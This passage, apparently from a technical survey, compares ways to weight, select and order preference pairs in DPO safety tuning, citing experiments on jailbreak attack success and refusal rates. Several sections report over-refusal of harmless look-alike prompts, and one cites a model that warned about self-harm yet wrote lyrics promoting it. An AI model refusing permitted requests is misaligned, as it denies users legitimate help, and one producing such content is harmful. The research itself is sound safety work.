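Byrd and Lipton tested the effect of class weights by training networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a strong effect early on. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that a network labelled "dog" was no longer clearly related to the class weights. Byrd and Lipton also compared 17 weightings, labelling each test image by majority vote over nine runs per weighting. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on an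 image's label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

The DPO loss has the same logistic shape as the loss in these experiments, which suggests how the effect of weighting would fade. For a well-learned pair, $\sigma(-u)$ is close to $e^{-u}$, so a weight of $w$ has about the same effect as lowering the scaled margin $u$ by $\log w$. The push on a pair, $w\,\sigma(-u)$, is 0.1 at a scaled margin of 2.2 for a pair with weight 1, and at 3.7 for a pair with weight 4. When both pushes have fallen to 0.0001, the margins are 9.2 and 10.6. The gap stays near $\log 4\approx1.4$ as both margins grow, so it becomes a smaller fraction of them.

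For linear models, theorists have proved that training on separable data approaches the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends on where the data points lie, not on their weights, though removing a point can move it. Deleting the less risky pairs may therefore have a lasting effect even where down-weighting them would not, because training eventually fits pairs with tiny weights but may not fit deleted ones.

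*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formalizes this finding. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarizes the theory as showing that importance weights on common losses do not change the learned model but can speed up learning on imbalanced data. It also cites evidence that larger models respond less to importance weights than smaller ones.

Weighting can substantially speed up the learning of rare classes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. With equal weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it was learning all four at a similar rate by step 70. They explain this with a simplified model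 in which the time needed to learn each distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. If common classes have 10 times as many examples, the model learns to tell them apart about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times sooner than the rare ones. Suitable weights make these times equal, and training still ends at the same solution as it would without them. The proof requires squared loss and a network flexible enough to fit all the labels.

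Early stopping can therefore preserve the effect of the weights. Safety tuning is usually short, often one to three passes through the data, so it may well end while the weights still matter. How soon they stop mattering in DPO is an open question, since Byrd and Lipton, like Zhao and Thrampoulidis, trained classifiers rather than models that write answers.

Regularisation, which restrains how far training can go, can also help example weights keep their influence. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty on large parameters restored some of that influence, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton were troubled that the strength of an unrelated penalty should determine how much an example's weight counts.

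DPO's constant $\beta$ comes from a penalty on moving away from the reference model, but it does not put a ceiling on the margin. If every pair has a single fixed label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, show that allowing for wrong labels changes this. If up to a share $\rho$ of the labels might be reversed, the scaled margin that minimises the worst-case loss is

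$$u^\star=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\qquad\text{for }0<\rho<\tfrac12$$

The target $u^\star$ is 2.9 for $\rho=5\%$ and 1.4 for $\rho=20\%$. From 50% upward it is 0, so the model learns nothing from the pair. Multiplying this whole loss by an example weight does not change $u^\star$. But when two pairs cannot both reach their targets, more training no longer removes the conflict, and the weights determine which pair gets closer to its target.

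### Weights and margin offsets

Amini and colleagues subtract an offset $\Delta$ inside the loss, which changes the push from $\sigma(-u)$ to $\sigma(\Delta-u)$. The table compares a weight of 4 with an offset of $\log 4\approx1.39$.

| Scaled margin $u$ | Plain DPO | Weight 4 | Offset 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 3.52 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

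A weight and an offset have nearly the same effect on well-learned pairs, but they differ greatly on wrongly ranked pairs, where a weight quadruples an already large push and an offset can never raise the push above 1. An offset therefore mostly keeps training going on pairs that plain DPO would treat as finished. It also limits the damage from a high-risk pair whose preference labels are swapped.

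The effect of a fixed offset shrinks over long training, as a weight's does, because 1.39 is small beside a margin of 20. Rescaling the margin has a more lasting effect. If the loss for risky pairs uses $u/2$ in place of $u$, those pairs need twice the margin of the others to reach the same loss, however long training lasts. *Thumb on the Scale* mentions a similar remedy, the vector-scaling loss, which remains effective on data where ordinary weights do not.

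Some weights change the target margin. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) first trains a reward model to estimate how much better the chosen answer is, then computes each pair's weight from that estimate. Suppose the true scaled margin is 1, so that people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, and the method aims to double the margin. It gives a weight of 1.20 to comparisons that A wins and 0.44 to those that B wins. A then has 88% of the total weight, which corresponds to a margin of 2. A risk weight attached to the prompt would multiply both kinds of comparison equally and leave the target at 1.

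Rho's weights raise the target for close pairs and lower it for clear ones, the opposite of an offset that grows with the difference in quality. In safety data, the clear pairs would include those that compare a plain refusal with dangerous instructions, so the method could weaken the pairs that risk weighting is meant to strengthen.

Rho also proves a stability guarantee for any weight that is fixed during policy training and never exceeds $w_{\max}$. The loss has a slope of at most $w_{\max}\beta$ with respect to the unscaled margin and a curvature of at most $w_{\max}\beta^2/4$, so a maximum weight of 4 can at most quadruple the plain DPO limits. Rho tested the effect of removing the cap by reversing the labels on clear pairs that made up 30% of a summarisation dataset. Gradients in the uncapped version spiked by orders of magnitude, while the capped version stayed close to plain DPO.

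### CVaR and entropic risk

The weights so far come from a risk score or a reward model. A developer can also derive them from the losses, by replacing the average loss with a measure that emphasises bad outcomes. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. For $N$ pairs, it equals the largest weighted average that a limited set of weights can produce:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{w}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\ell_i\qquad\text{with}\quad 0\le w_i\le\frac1\alpha,\quad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i=1$$

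The maximum gives the worst pair the full weight of $1/\alpha$, then the next worst, until the weights add up to $N$. With ten pairs and $\alpha=0.2$, the two worst pairs have a weight of 5 and the other eight have 0. With $\alpha=0.25$, the two worst have a weight of 4, the third has 2 and the rest have 0. An equivalent formula, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* with a slightly different notation, avoids sorting the pairs:

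$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\ \Bigl\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)\Bigr\}$$

The best $\eta$ is the loss at which the worst fraction begins.

Entropic risk has a gentler slope. It is the logarithm of an average of exponentials,

$$\frac1\lambda\log\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\lambda\ell_i}\Bigr)$$

and its gradient weights each pair in proportion to $e^{\lambda\ell_i}$. The measure approaches the ordinary average as $\lambda$ approaches 0 and the single worst loss as $\lambda$ grows. No pair's weight ever falls to exactly zero. The table applies both measures to the fresh, learned and wrongly ranked pairs from above.

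| Pair | Loss | CVaR, worst half | CVaR, worst third | Entropic, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.69 | 1 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Learned | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wrongly ranked | 2.13 | 2 | 3 | 2.18 |

DPO already gives the wrongly ranked pair the largest gradient weight of the three, and these risk measures increase it further. CVaR over the worst third raises that weight from 0.88 to 2.64 and gives the other two pairs zero weight.

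Neither measure accounts for how dangerous an answer would be. A pair about a mocking birthday card gets the full weight if the model misranks it badly, and so does a pair whose labels are reversed. A developer can account for harm by multiplying each pair's loss by a severity score before applying the measure. If the pair the model has already learned concerned a danger 20 times as severe as the others, its adjusted loss would be 2.54, and CVaR over the worst third would select it.

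If each pair's loss is a convex function of the parameters, then CVaR and entropic risk are convex too. Any local minimum is then also a global minimum, and standard methods can find it. Language model training does not meet this condition. CVaR is also difficult to use with small batches. In a batch of 16 pairs, the worst 5% is less than one pair, so each step uses the gradient of a single pair.

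### Raising the weight of the worst group

Group-robust optimisation applies the same idea to groups of pairs, such as harm categories, and minimises the loss of the worst group. Ramesh and colleagues call their version GRPO, an abbreviation it shares with an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm. If $L_g$ is the average DPO loss of group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\,\max_{v}\sum_g v_g L_g(\theta)\qquad\text{with}\quad v_g\ge0,\quad\sum_g v_g=1$$

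In each round, the algorithm multiplies a group's weight $v_g$ by an exponential of that group's loss, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, then updates the model with a weighted gradient step. In a simplified version with two equal groups, suppose the losses are 0.7 and 0.3 and both weights start at 0.5. With a step size of 1, one update moves the weights to 0.60 and 0.40. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the group with the higher loss would have 98% of the weight.

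The group-robust method differs from weighting by rarity. When Ramesh and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size but different difficulty, inverse-frequency weights had no effect because neither group was rarer, while the group-robust method reduced the worst group's loss. They also tested the method on Gemma-2B with survey answers from five countries, where it shifted weight toward the two groups whose answers the model initially ranked least accurately. They suggest grouping data by topic or by whether it is helpful or harmful, but warn that focusing on the worst case may lower average performance.

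More training cannot always help the worst group. If annotators disagree on 30% of the pairs in a category, no model can get the average loss there below 0.61, only slightly below the 0.69 at the start of training. Such a category can keep a large weight indefinitely, while a dangerous category with consistent labels loses its weight as soon as the model learns it.

Ramesh and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between the worst-group loss their method reaches and the lowest possible one. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The proof applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, and assumes a bounded, convex loss that does not change too sharply. These conditions hold when a developer trains only the final layer of the model, but not when training changes the deeper layers, as most safety tuning does.

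Jian and Yang limit how far the group weights can move from the groups' original shares, which prevents one group from dominating the objective. They also bound the error that comes from having a finite dataset. The bound on the parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the size of the smallest group, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples in that group. If a developer had 100,000 pairs about insults and 50 about poisons, the 50 would largely determine the bound. The proof requires a model with fixed features and one trained layer, and data that vary enough in every direction. Both guarantees concern how well the model fits preference pairs, and neither limits how often it will give a harmful answer.

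### Risk across examples, answers and continuations

Researchers use "risk" for three different things, and a method that reduces one may do little for the others. CVaR over a dataset concerns the pairs with the highest losses. A harmful rate concerns bad answers to one prompt. Some recent methods address the risk of bad continuations within a single answer. For example, after the words "for extra strength, add", a model might name a harmless product or one that releases toxic gas.

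A model can rank every training pair correctly, and so have a low CVaR over the dataset, but still give a harmful answer to one of the prompts 2% of the time. If each harmful answer has a harm score of 10 and the others score 0, the average score for that prompt is 0.2, but the CVaR over its worst 2% of answers is 10. A fixed preference pair contains only two answers, so a developer has to sample new ones to measure the CVaR for a single prompt, as an adversarial search does.

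A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A nested risk measure applies CVaR or entropic risk at every token, working backwards from the end of the answer. This is much more cautious than applying it once to whole answers. Suppose an answer has a harm score of 1 if the model makes two bad choices in a row, each with a probability of 10%, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.01, and CVaR over the worst 10% of complete answers is 0.1. Nested CVaR uses only the worst 10% of outcomes at each choice, which gives 1.

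Ra-DPO, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, builds a nested measure into the DPO loss:

$$\ell^{\text{Ra}}=-\log\sigma(u-\delta),\qquad \delta=\beta\bigl[D(y_l)-D(y_w)\bigr]$$

$D(y)$ sums a risk measure over the tokens of answer $y$, where the measure reflects how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have drifted from the reference model's. When the drift is greater along the rejected answer, $\delta$ is positive and a larger margin is needed to reach the same loss. Ra-DPO therefore adds an offset rather than a weight. Because $\delta$ depends on the model being trained, the offset changes during training and adds its own term to the gradient.

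In Ra-DPO, "risk" means drift, which can damage a model's general abilities. The loss does not measure whether a continuation is harmful. Zhang and colleagues compared Ra-DPO with a token-level version of DPO that uses ordinary averages. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on conversations with an assistant, Ra-DPO almost always ranked answers more accurately and drifted less.

*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, does include harm. The method first trains a model to be helpful, then uses that model as the reference for a second round of training on safety preferences. Both rounds use nested risk measures. In the theory, the model maximises reward while keeping a risk-adjusted cost of harm below a limit. The paper proves that, under an idealised algorithm, reward never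 falls from one step to the next and the cost always stays within the limit. That algorithm has to know the exact reward and cost of every possible next token and find the best policy at each step.

In practice, they recommend a simpler version that fixes the safety penalty at a deliberately high strength, then averages the parameters of the helpful model and the safety-trained one in a chosen ratio. The guarantee does not cover this averaging, so evidence for it has to come from experiments.

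One experiment used R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 interactions, to test whether models could recognise unsafe behavior. SACPO, a similar two-step method without the risk measure, caught 83% of the unsafe cases but correctly cleared only 23% of the safe ones. Stepwise alignment caught 81% and cleared 49% with CVaR, and caught 91% and cleared 31% with entropic risk. The CVaR version therefore cleared more than twice as many safe cases as SACPO while catching nearly as many unsafe ones. However, recognising unsafe behavior is a different task from refusing to take part in it.

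Zhang and colleagues also report that their method suppresses rare but severe harmful answers. They tested it on 83 adversarial prompts, with another language model as the judge, and its safety scores were higher and less variable than those of the alternatives. That is too few prompts to establish much about rare failures, since even a perfect result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.5%.

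## Experiments on selecting and ordering examples by difficulty

Safety tuning is often short enough that emphasizing some examples can affect the finished model, but theory gives no estimate of the effect's size. Several groups have measured it by changing which examples the model trains on or their order, and most did not change the loss. They ranked examples by difficulty, which reflects at most the probability component of a risk score.

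### Training on the prompts a model fails most often

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) selected training prompts by how often the target model failed on them. They used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs, so the loss included no rejected answers and their results apply only indirectly to DPO.

The starting set was 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of requests wrapped in role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar disguises. The target models were two Llama models that already had safety training, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 64 times, and three judges voted on every answer. A prompt's harmful rate was the share of its answers that at least two judges labelled harmful.

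The 8B model never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of the prompts and always gave one to 5. Gupta and colleagues dropped both groups because the first left nothing to correct and the second had no safe answers to learn from. This left 2,388 prompts for the 8B model, and the same rule left 2,488 for the 3B model. For each prompt, they picked one of the model's own harmless answers at random as the training target and used it in every version of the experiment.

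The experiment compared five training arms. One arm used the hardest half of the pool, meaning the prompts with the highest harmful rates, in descending order. Another used a random half of the same pool, and a control arm used the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. The two mixed arms repeated the hardest-half and random-half training but alternated each harmful prompt with a harmless one written in the style of an attack. The target answers for these harmless look-alikes complied with the request.

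The table gives the results on WildJailbreak's separate test prompts.

| Training | 8B: attack success | 8B: look-alikes refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
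| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Without look-alikes (harmless prompts that resemble an attack) in the training data, it made little difference whether the model trained on the hardest half of the examples or a random half. Both brought attack success close to zero and left the model refusing most look-alikes. With look-alikes mixed in, training on the hardest half left attack success 35% lower on the 8B model and 50% lower on the 3B model than training on the random half. It also raised refusals of look-alikes by 19 and 14 percentage points, respectively. On plain harmless prompts, training on the hardest half led to slightly fewer refusals on the 8B model (14.3% against 16.7%) but more on the 3B model (19.0% against 13.7%).

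The comparison tests ordering as well as selection. The hardest-half arm trained on its hardest prompts first, and the learning rate fell during training, so those prompts got the largest steps. The two arms also overlapped considerably, because a random half of the pool contains about half of the hardest prompts. On the 8B model, they shared roughly 600 of their 1,194 harmful prompts, and no arm trained on the easier half alone.

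Gupta and colleagues chose the halfway cutoff after looking at the distribution of harmful rates. They reasoned that models would learn little from the easier half because its prompts caused so few failures. For the 8B model, 76% of the prompts in that half had at most 3 failures in 64 tries, and 39% had exactly one. Chance determines much of the ranking among such prompts, but it matters less at the cutoff, which was 6 failures in 64 tries for the 8B model and 8 for the 3B model.

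The study reports one training run per arm, with one random seed, one pass through the data and no error bars. The control arm gives some idea of how much attack success can vary for unrelated reasons. On the 3B model, attack success fell from 20.1% to 11.8% after training on 1,244 harmless prompts and was 15.7% after twice as many. Both changes are larger than the 3.4-point gap between the mixed arms. The best evidence that the gap is real is that it has the same direction and nearly the same size on both models.

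### Comparing the arms at equal attack success

Gupta and colleagues conclude that training on the hardest prompts shifts the trade-off toward safety. A developer could get such a shift without measuring difficulty, by including fewer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Selecting prompts by difficulty is worthwhile only if the resulting model refuses fewer harmless prompts than a model trained on randomly chosen prompts with the same attack success rate.

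No random arm in the experiment matches the hardest-half arm on attack success. A rough calculation, which Gupta and colleagues do not make, can fill the gap by drawing a straight line between the unmixed and mixed random arms. On the 8B model, the line predicts this refusal rate at an attack success of 5.1%:

$$30.0+\frac{7.9-5.1}{7.9-3.1}\,(78.6-30.0)\approx 58$$

The mixed hardest-half arm refused 49.0%, about 9 points less than the line predicts. On the 3B model, it refused 66.2%, again about 9 points below the predicted 75%. These gaps suggest that selection did more than move the models along one trade-off.

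A developer could reach any point on the straight line by sending each request to one of the two random-arm models at random. But a single model trained with an intermediate share of look-alikes might do better than the line. For example, if each halving of attack success added the same number of points to the refusal rate, the predictions would be 53% and 66%, and the advantage would be about 4 points on the 8B model and zero on the 3B model.

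The advantage also shrinks on WildGuardMix, another test set on which Gupta and colleagues measured the same two rates. There, the straight-line calculation puts the hardest half ahead by about 3 points on the 8B model and 2 on the 3B. The refusal rates for WildJailbreak are all consistent with a test set of 210 look-alikes, and at that size a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Selecting by harmful rate may therefore improve the trade-off a little, but most of its visible effect is an exchange of refusals for safety that a different mixture could also produce. Running a random arm several times with different shares of look-alikes would test this directly.

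### Easy-to-hard training with DPO

Other researchers have had success starting with the easiest examples. Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, introduced a staged form of DPO called Curri-DPO. Each prompt had four answers rated for quality. They paired the best answer with the worst, then with the third-best, then with the second-best, and trained on these three sets in that order. After each stage, the trained model became the reference model for the next.

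Their main tests measured helpfulness. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.43 with the updated reference and 6.94 with the original reference throughout. When they ranked the pairs by the model's own probabilities instead of GPT-4's ratings, the updated reference did worse on MT-Bench (7.01 against 7.36) but better on three other tests.

Pattnaik and colleagues also ran a small safety test on adversarial prompts. Curri-DPO won 69.0% of comparisons against the model before preference training, and plain DPO won 59.4%. A win means only that the judge preferred one answer to the other. In one example that they present as safer, the model warned about self-harm but then wrote the requested song lyrics promoting it.

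Kumar and colleagues adapted the idea to safety in a method called Staged-Competence. They trained on about 7,400 cleaned pairs, each with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. The models were versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B with their built-in safety training removed. Before the preference training, these models gave harmful answers to 73% to 94% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

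To score a pair, the untuned model first writes its own answer $\hat y$ to the prompt. An encoder then turns each answer into a vector $e(\cdot)$, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors, and the score compares their directions:

$$a=\cos\bigl(e(\hat y),e(y_w)\bigr)-\cos\bigl(e(\hat y),e(y_l)\bigr)$$

If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.7 to the safe answer and 0.4 to the unsafe one, the score is 0.3 and the pair counts as fairly easy. If the similarities are 0.3 and 0.8, the score is −0.5 and the pair counts as hard. The score depends on a single sampled answer, so a second sample could move a pair up or down the ranking.

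Training runs in three stages, from the easiest third of the pairs to the hardest, and the reference model changes after each stage. After $t$ of a stage's $T$ steps, the model draws from the easiest fraction

$$c(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac tT+c_0^2},\qquad c_0=0.01$$

This starts at 1%, reaches about half after a quarter of the steps and reaches 100% at the end. The schedule amounts to a set of example weights. Give each pair in a stage a rank $d$ from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair becomes available when $c(t)=d$, which happens after a fraction $d^2$ of the steps if the small constant $c_0$ is ignored. If every batch draws evenly from the available pairs, the number of draws relative to the average is

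$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{du}{\sqrt u}=2(1-d)$$

The easiest pair in each stage therefore gets about twice the average emphasis, the middle pair gets the average, and the hardest gets almost none. The stages get equal emphasis because each third of the data gets a third of the training steps.

Kumar and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, the average share of harmful answers was 23.5% after standard DPO and 9.9% after Staged-Competence. Across five kinds of attack, the average success rate was 37.4% after standard DPO and 20.9% after Staged-Competence. In categories of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, and in the others it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. Kumar and colleagues stress that the rare categories had the larger drop in percentage points, but the share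 fell by about three-quarters in both groups.

### Separating the order from the reference updates

Staged-Competence changes several things at once, so Kumar and colleagues also trained simpler versions of it. The table gives the average share of harmful answers on the same three benchmarks. "Growing pool" means drawing pairs according to the schedule $c(t)$.

| Method | Drawing of pairs | Reference | LLaMA | Qwen | Yi | Average |
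|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | random | fixed | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Sequential | easy to hard | fixed | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Sqrt-Competence | growing pool | fixed | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Curri-DPO | three stages, random within each | updated | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Staged-Competence | three stages, growing pool in each | updated | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

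Sorting the pairs from easy to hard, with no other change, lowered the average by about 4 points. The growing pool had the largest effect, lowering the average by 9.6 points in single-stage training and 9.2 in three-stage training. Dividing the data into stages and updating the reference lowered the average by 4.5 points without the growing pool and 4.0 with it.

The growing pool both orders the pairs and samples the easy ones more often, so its advantage over plain sorting may come from that extra sampling. Most of the advantage comes from the results on Qwen. On LLaMA, plain sorting did slightly better than the growing pool when both used a single stage.

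The effect of updating the reference model is harder to isolate, because every method that did so also trained on the pairs in stages of increasing difficulty. No safety experiment kept the reference fixed across these stages, or updated it between random thirds of the data. Pattnaik and colleagues compared fixed and updated references in staged training, but on helpfulness.

Updating the reference model could help even if difficulty did not matter. Each new reference resets every margin to 0, so the DPO loss again pushes on each pair as strongly as it did at the start of training. The loss also no longer holds the model close to where it started. The results fit this explanation. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, standard DPO lowered the log-probability of each token by 3.3 on average, and Staged-Competence lowered it by 9.0. All the methods used the same $\beta$ and learning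 rate. Standard DPO with a smaller $\beta$, which also lets the model move further, would have been a useful comparison.

The larger shift modestly reduced general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge across academic subjects, was 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than after standard DPO. Models trained with either method refused between 0% and 1.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest. But Kumar and colleagues did not test long harmless prompts that resemble attacks, where Gupta and colleagues found most of the damage.

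The gains were also much smaller on models that had kept their original safety training. In single runs on these models, an average of 2.1% of answers on the three benchmarks were harmful after standard DPO, compared with 1.3% after Staged-Competence. On versions of Qwen3 without safety training, the advantage over standard DPO grew with model size, from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion, again in single runs.

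With 75% of the pairs, Staged-Competence still beat standard DPO on every benchmark, but with 50% it did worse than standard DPO on Qwen. With 45,175 pairs from another dataset, it lowered the share of harmful answers from 58.5% to 23.2% on Qwen but only from 72.2% to 65.6% on LLaMA.

### The case against difficult examples

A model that starts with easy pairs still trains on the hard ones eventually. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment: The Hidden Risks of Difficult Examples*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO should leave out the hardest pairs because they exceed the model's capacity.

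Difficulty was measured by splitting the dataset in half, training a model on each half with DPO and calculating its loss on the pairs it had not seen. These losses were averaged over three random splits. A pair counts as difficult if models trained on similar data still rank its two answers wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin. Models learned held-out pairs in nearly the same order across different training subsets and random seeds, so the difficulty ranking was stable.

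They then trained four models on two general preference datasets, running each version of the training three times. Standard DPO drew pairs at random, a second version sorted them from easy to hard, and a third used only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. In the sorted version, helpfulness rose at first and then fell once training reached the difficult pairs. The easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones. On one standard test, a Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.1% with standard DPO to 27.1% with the easiest half in sorted order.

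Gao and colleagues tested simpler explanations for the decline. Changing the learning rate did not prevent it, and neither did mixing random pairs into the later batches. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not help either, which they take as evidence that wrong labels are not the main problem. But that test can only rule out the possibility that most of those labels are wrong. If a quarter were wrong, reversing all of them would correct that quarter and make the other three-quarters wrong.

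They support the capacity explanation with results from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. If larger models cope better with difficult pairs, an easy-to-hard order should matter less for them. But Kumar and colleagues found that the advantage of their method grew with model size. The two studies used different tasks and measures of difficulty, so the trends may not be comparable.

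Newer experiments suggest that the choice of loss is part of the problem. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, define a difficult pair as one whose answers have nearly the same quality rating. Models trained with DPO on 5,000 such pairs were less helpful than models trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs with a wide gap in ratings. The usual explanation is that DPO can lower the probability of both answers when they are similar, and that supervised fine-tuning avoids this.

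Pang and colleagues used DPO on the easier pairs, then fine-tuned the model on only the chosen answers from the 7,387 hardest. On AlpacaEval 2, a helpfulness test, a Llama-3-8B model trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. The result depended heavily on how many pairs they treated as difficult. With a looser threshold that covered about half the dataset, the win rate fell to 3.8%. On Arena-Hard, another helpfulness test, the method did worse than ordinary DPO on the same model.

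Their comparison also weakens the case for leaving out difficult pairs. On an instruction-tuned Llama model, Gao and colleagues' method had a length-adjusted win rate of 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO. Poor tuning could explain the low score, but the method's benefit does not carry over automatically to a new starting model.

### Hardest prompts and easiest pairs

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions of "difficult". Suppose the target model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time to the question about which cleaning products to mix. Gupta and colleagues would place the question in the hardest half, since their cutoff on the 8B model was 9.4%. Kumar and colleagues sample one answer, which would be safe 80% of the time, so they would usually classify the preference pair as easy. Pang and colleagues would probably also classify it as easy if it paired a clear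 refusal with a dangerous recipe, because one answer is plainly better.

Many prompts in the hardest half were of this kind. On the 8B model, nearly two-thirds of them had harmful rates below 40%. They counted as hard only because the model almost never failed on most prompts in the pool. Kumar and colleagues started with models that failed on most harmful requests, so their hard pairs were further from what the models already did well. A developer who trains an aligned model on its occasional failures could be using pairs similar to the easy ones in Staged-Competence. Nobody has scored the same examples with both methods, so the size of the overlap is unknown.

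The training methods differ too. Supervised fine-tuning on a safe answer that the model itself wrote requires a small change, because the model already gives such answers some of the time. Gupta and colleagues excluded every prompt for which the model had never written a safe answer. DPO on a fixed dataset has no such filter and may have to raise the probability of an answer that the model would almost never write. Pang and colleagues describe a separate problem, two answers of nearly equal quality, which should be rarer in safety data that pairs refusals with harmful answers.

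Which selection looks better can also depend on the test. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, selected 1,200 safety prompts by how many different risks they covered, not by difficulty. They measured coverage with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which correspond to topics such as fraud or biological weapons. The simplest version of their method picked the prompts that added the most new safety features, which favoured long, attack-style prompts. Another version used the number of new features per word. They trained a model on each selection with supervised fine-tuning.

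| Selection | Attacks, S-Eval | Attacks, SALAD-Bench | Plain requests, S-Eval | Plain requests, SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.3% | 19.7% | 8.0% | 3.5% |
| Most new features | 16.9% | 11.8% | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| Most new features per word | 17.3% | 10.0% | 6.4% | 2.2% |

The figures are shares of unsafe answers. Favouring long prompts made the model safer against disguised requests but slightly less safe on plain ones. Correcting for length removed the loss of safety on plain requests. Gupta and colleagues found no similar side effect in their experiment, where the models in both mixed arms gave harmful answers to less than 2% of the plainly harmful requests in a separate test. Li and colleagues did not measure over-refusal in this comparison, and they give a single figure for each selection.

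These differences explain why training on the hardest prompts and starting with the easiest pairs can both help, but they do not show which order is better for a given model. Kumar and colleagues did not run their pairs from hardest to easiest, and Gupta and colleagues did not try the reverse of their order. When Pattnaik and colleagues reversed Curri-DPO on a 13-billion-parameter model, the model's win rate on a 218-question helpfulness test fell from 76.1% to 70.6%, about the same as the 71.7% for plain DPO. With so few questions, a gap of about 5 points could easily be due to chance.

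## Experiments with losses weighted by severity, category or tail risk

Difficulty measures how likely a model is to fail, not how bad the failure would be. Other experiments build severity labels, harm categories or the worst outcomes into the loss or reward. Most use PKU-SafeRLHF or a subset of it, and few check whether the trained model refuses harmless requests.

### Preference games with risk over opponents

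Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to play a game against itself. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a judge estimates the probability that people would prefer each one to other answers the model has written. Ordinary self-play training averages these probabilities, whereas risk-sensitive training gives more weight to the comparisons in which an answer does worst.

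The loss is a squared error:

$$\ell=\Bigl(m(y,y')-\frac1\beta\bigl[R(y)-R(y')\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

Here $m(y,y')$ is the margin of answer $y$ over answer $y'$, and $R(y)$ summarises how well $y$ does against its opponents. With eight opponents, CVaR over the worst quarter averages the two lowest probabilities.

Suppose answer A to the wifi question has a 0.9 probability of beating each of six opponents, a 0.3 probability of beating a seventh and a 0.1 probability of beating an eighth, while answer B has a 0.65 probability of beating each of the eight. The average is 0.725 for A and 0.65 for B, so ordinary training favours A. The CVaR, here the average of the two lowest probabilities, is 0.2 for A and 0.65 for B, so risk-sensitive training favours B.

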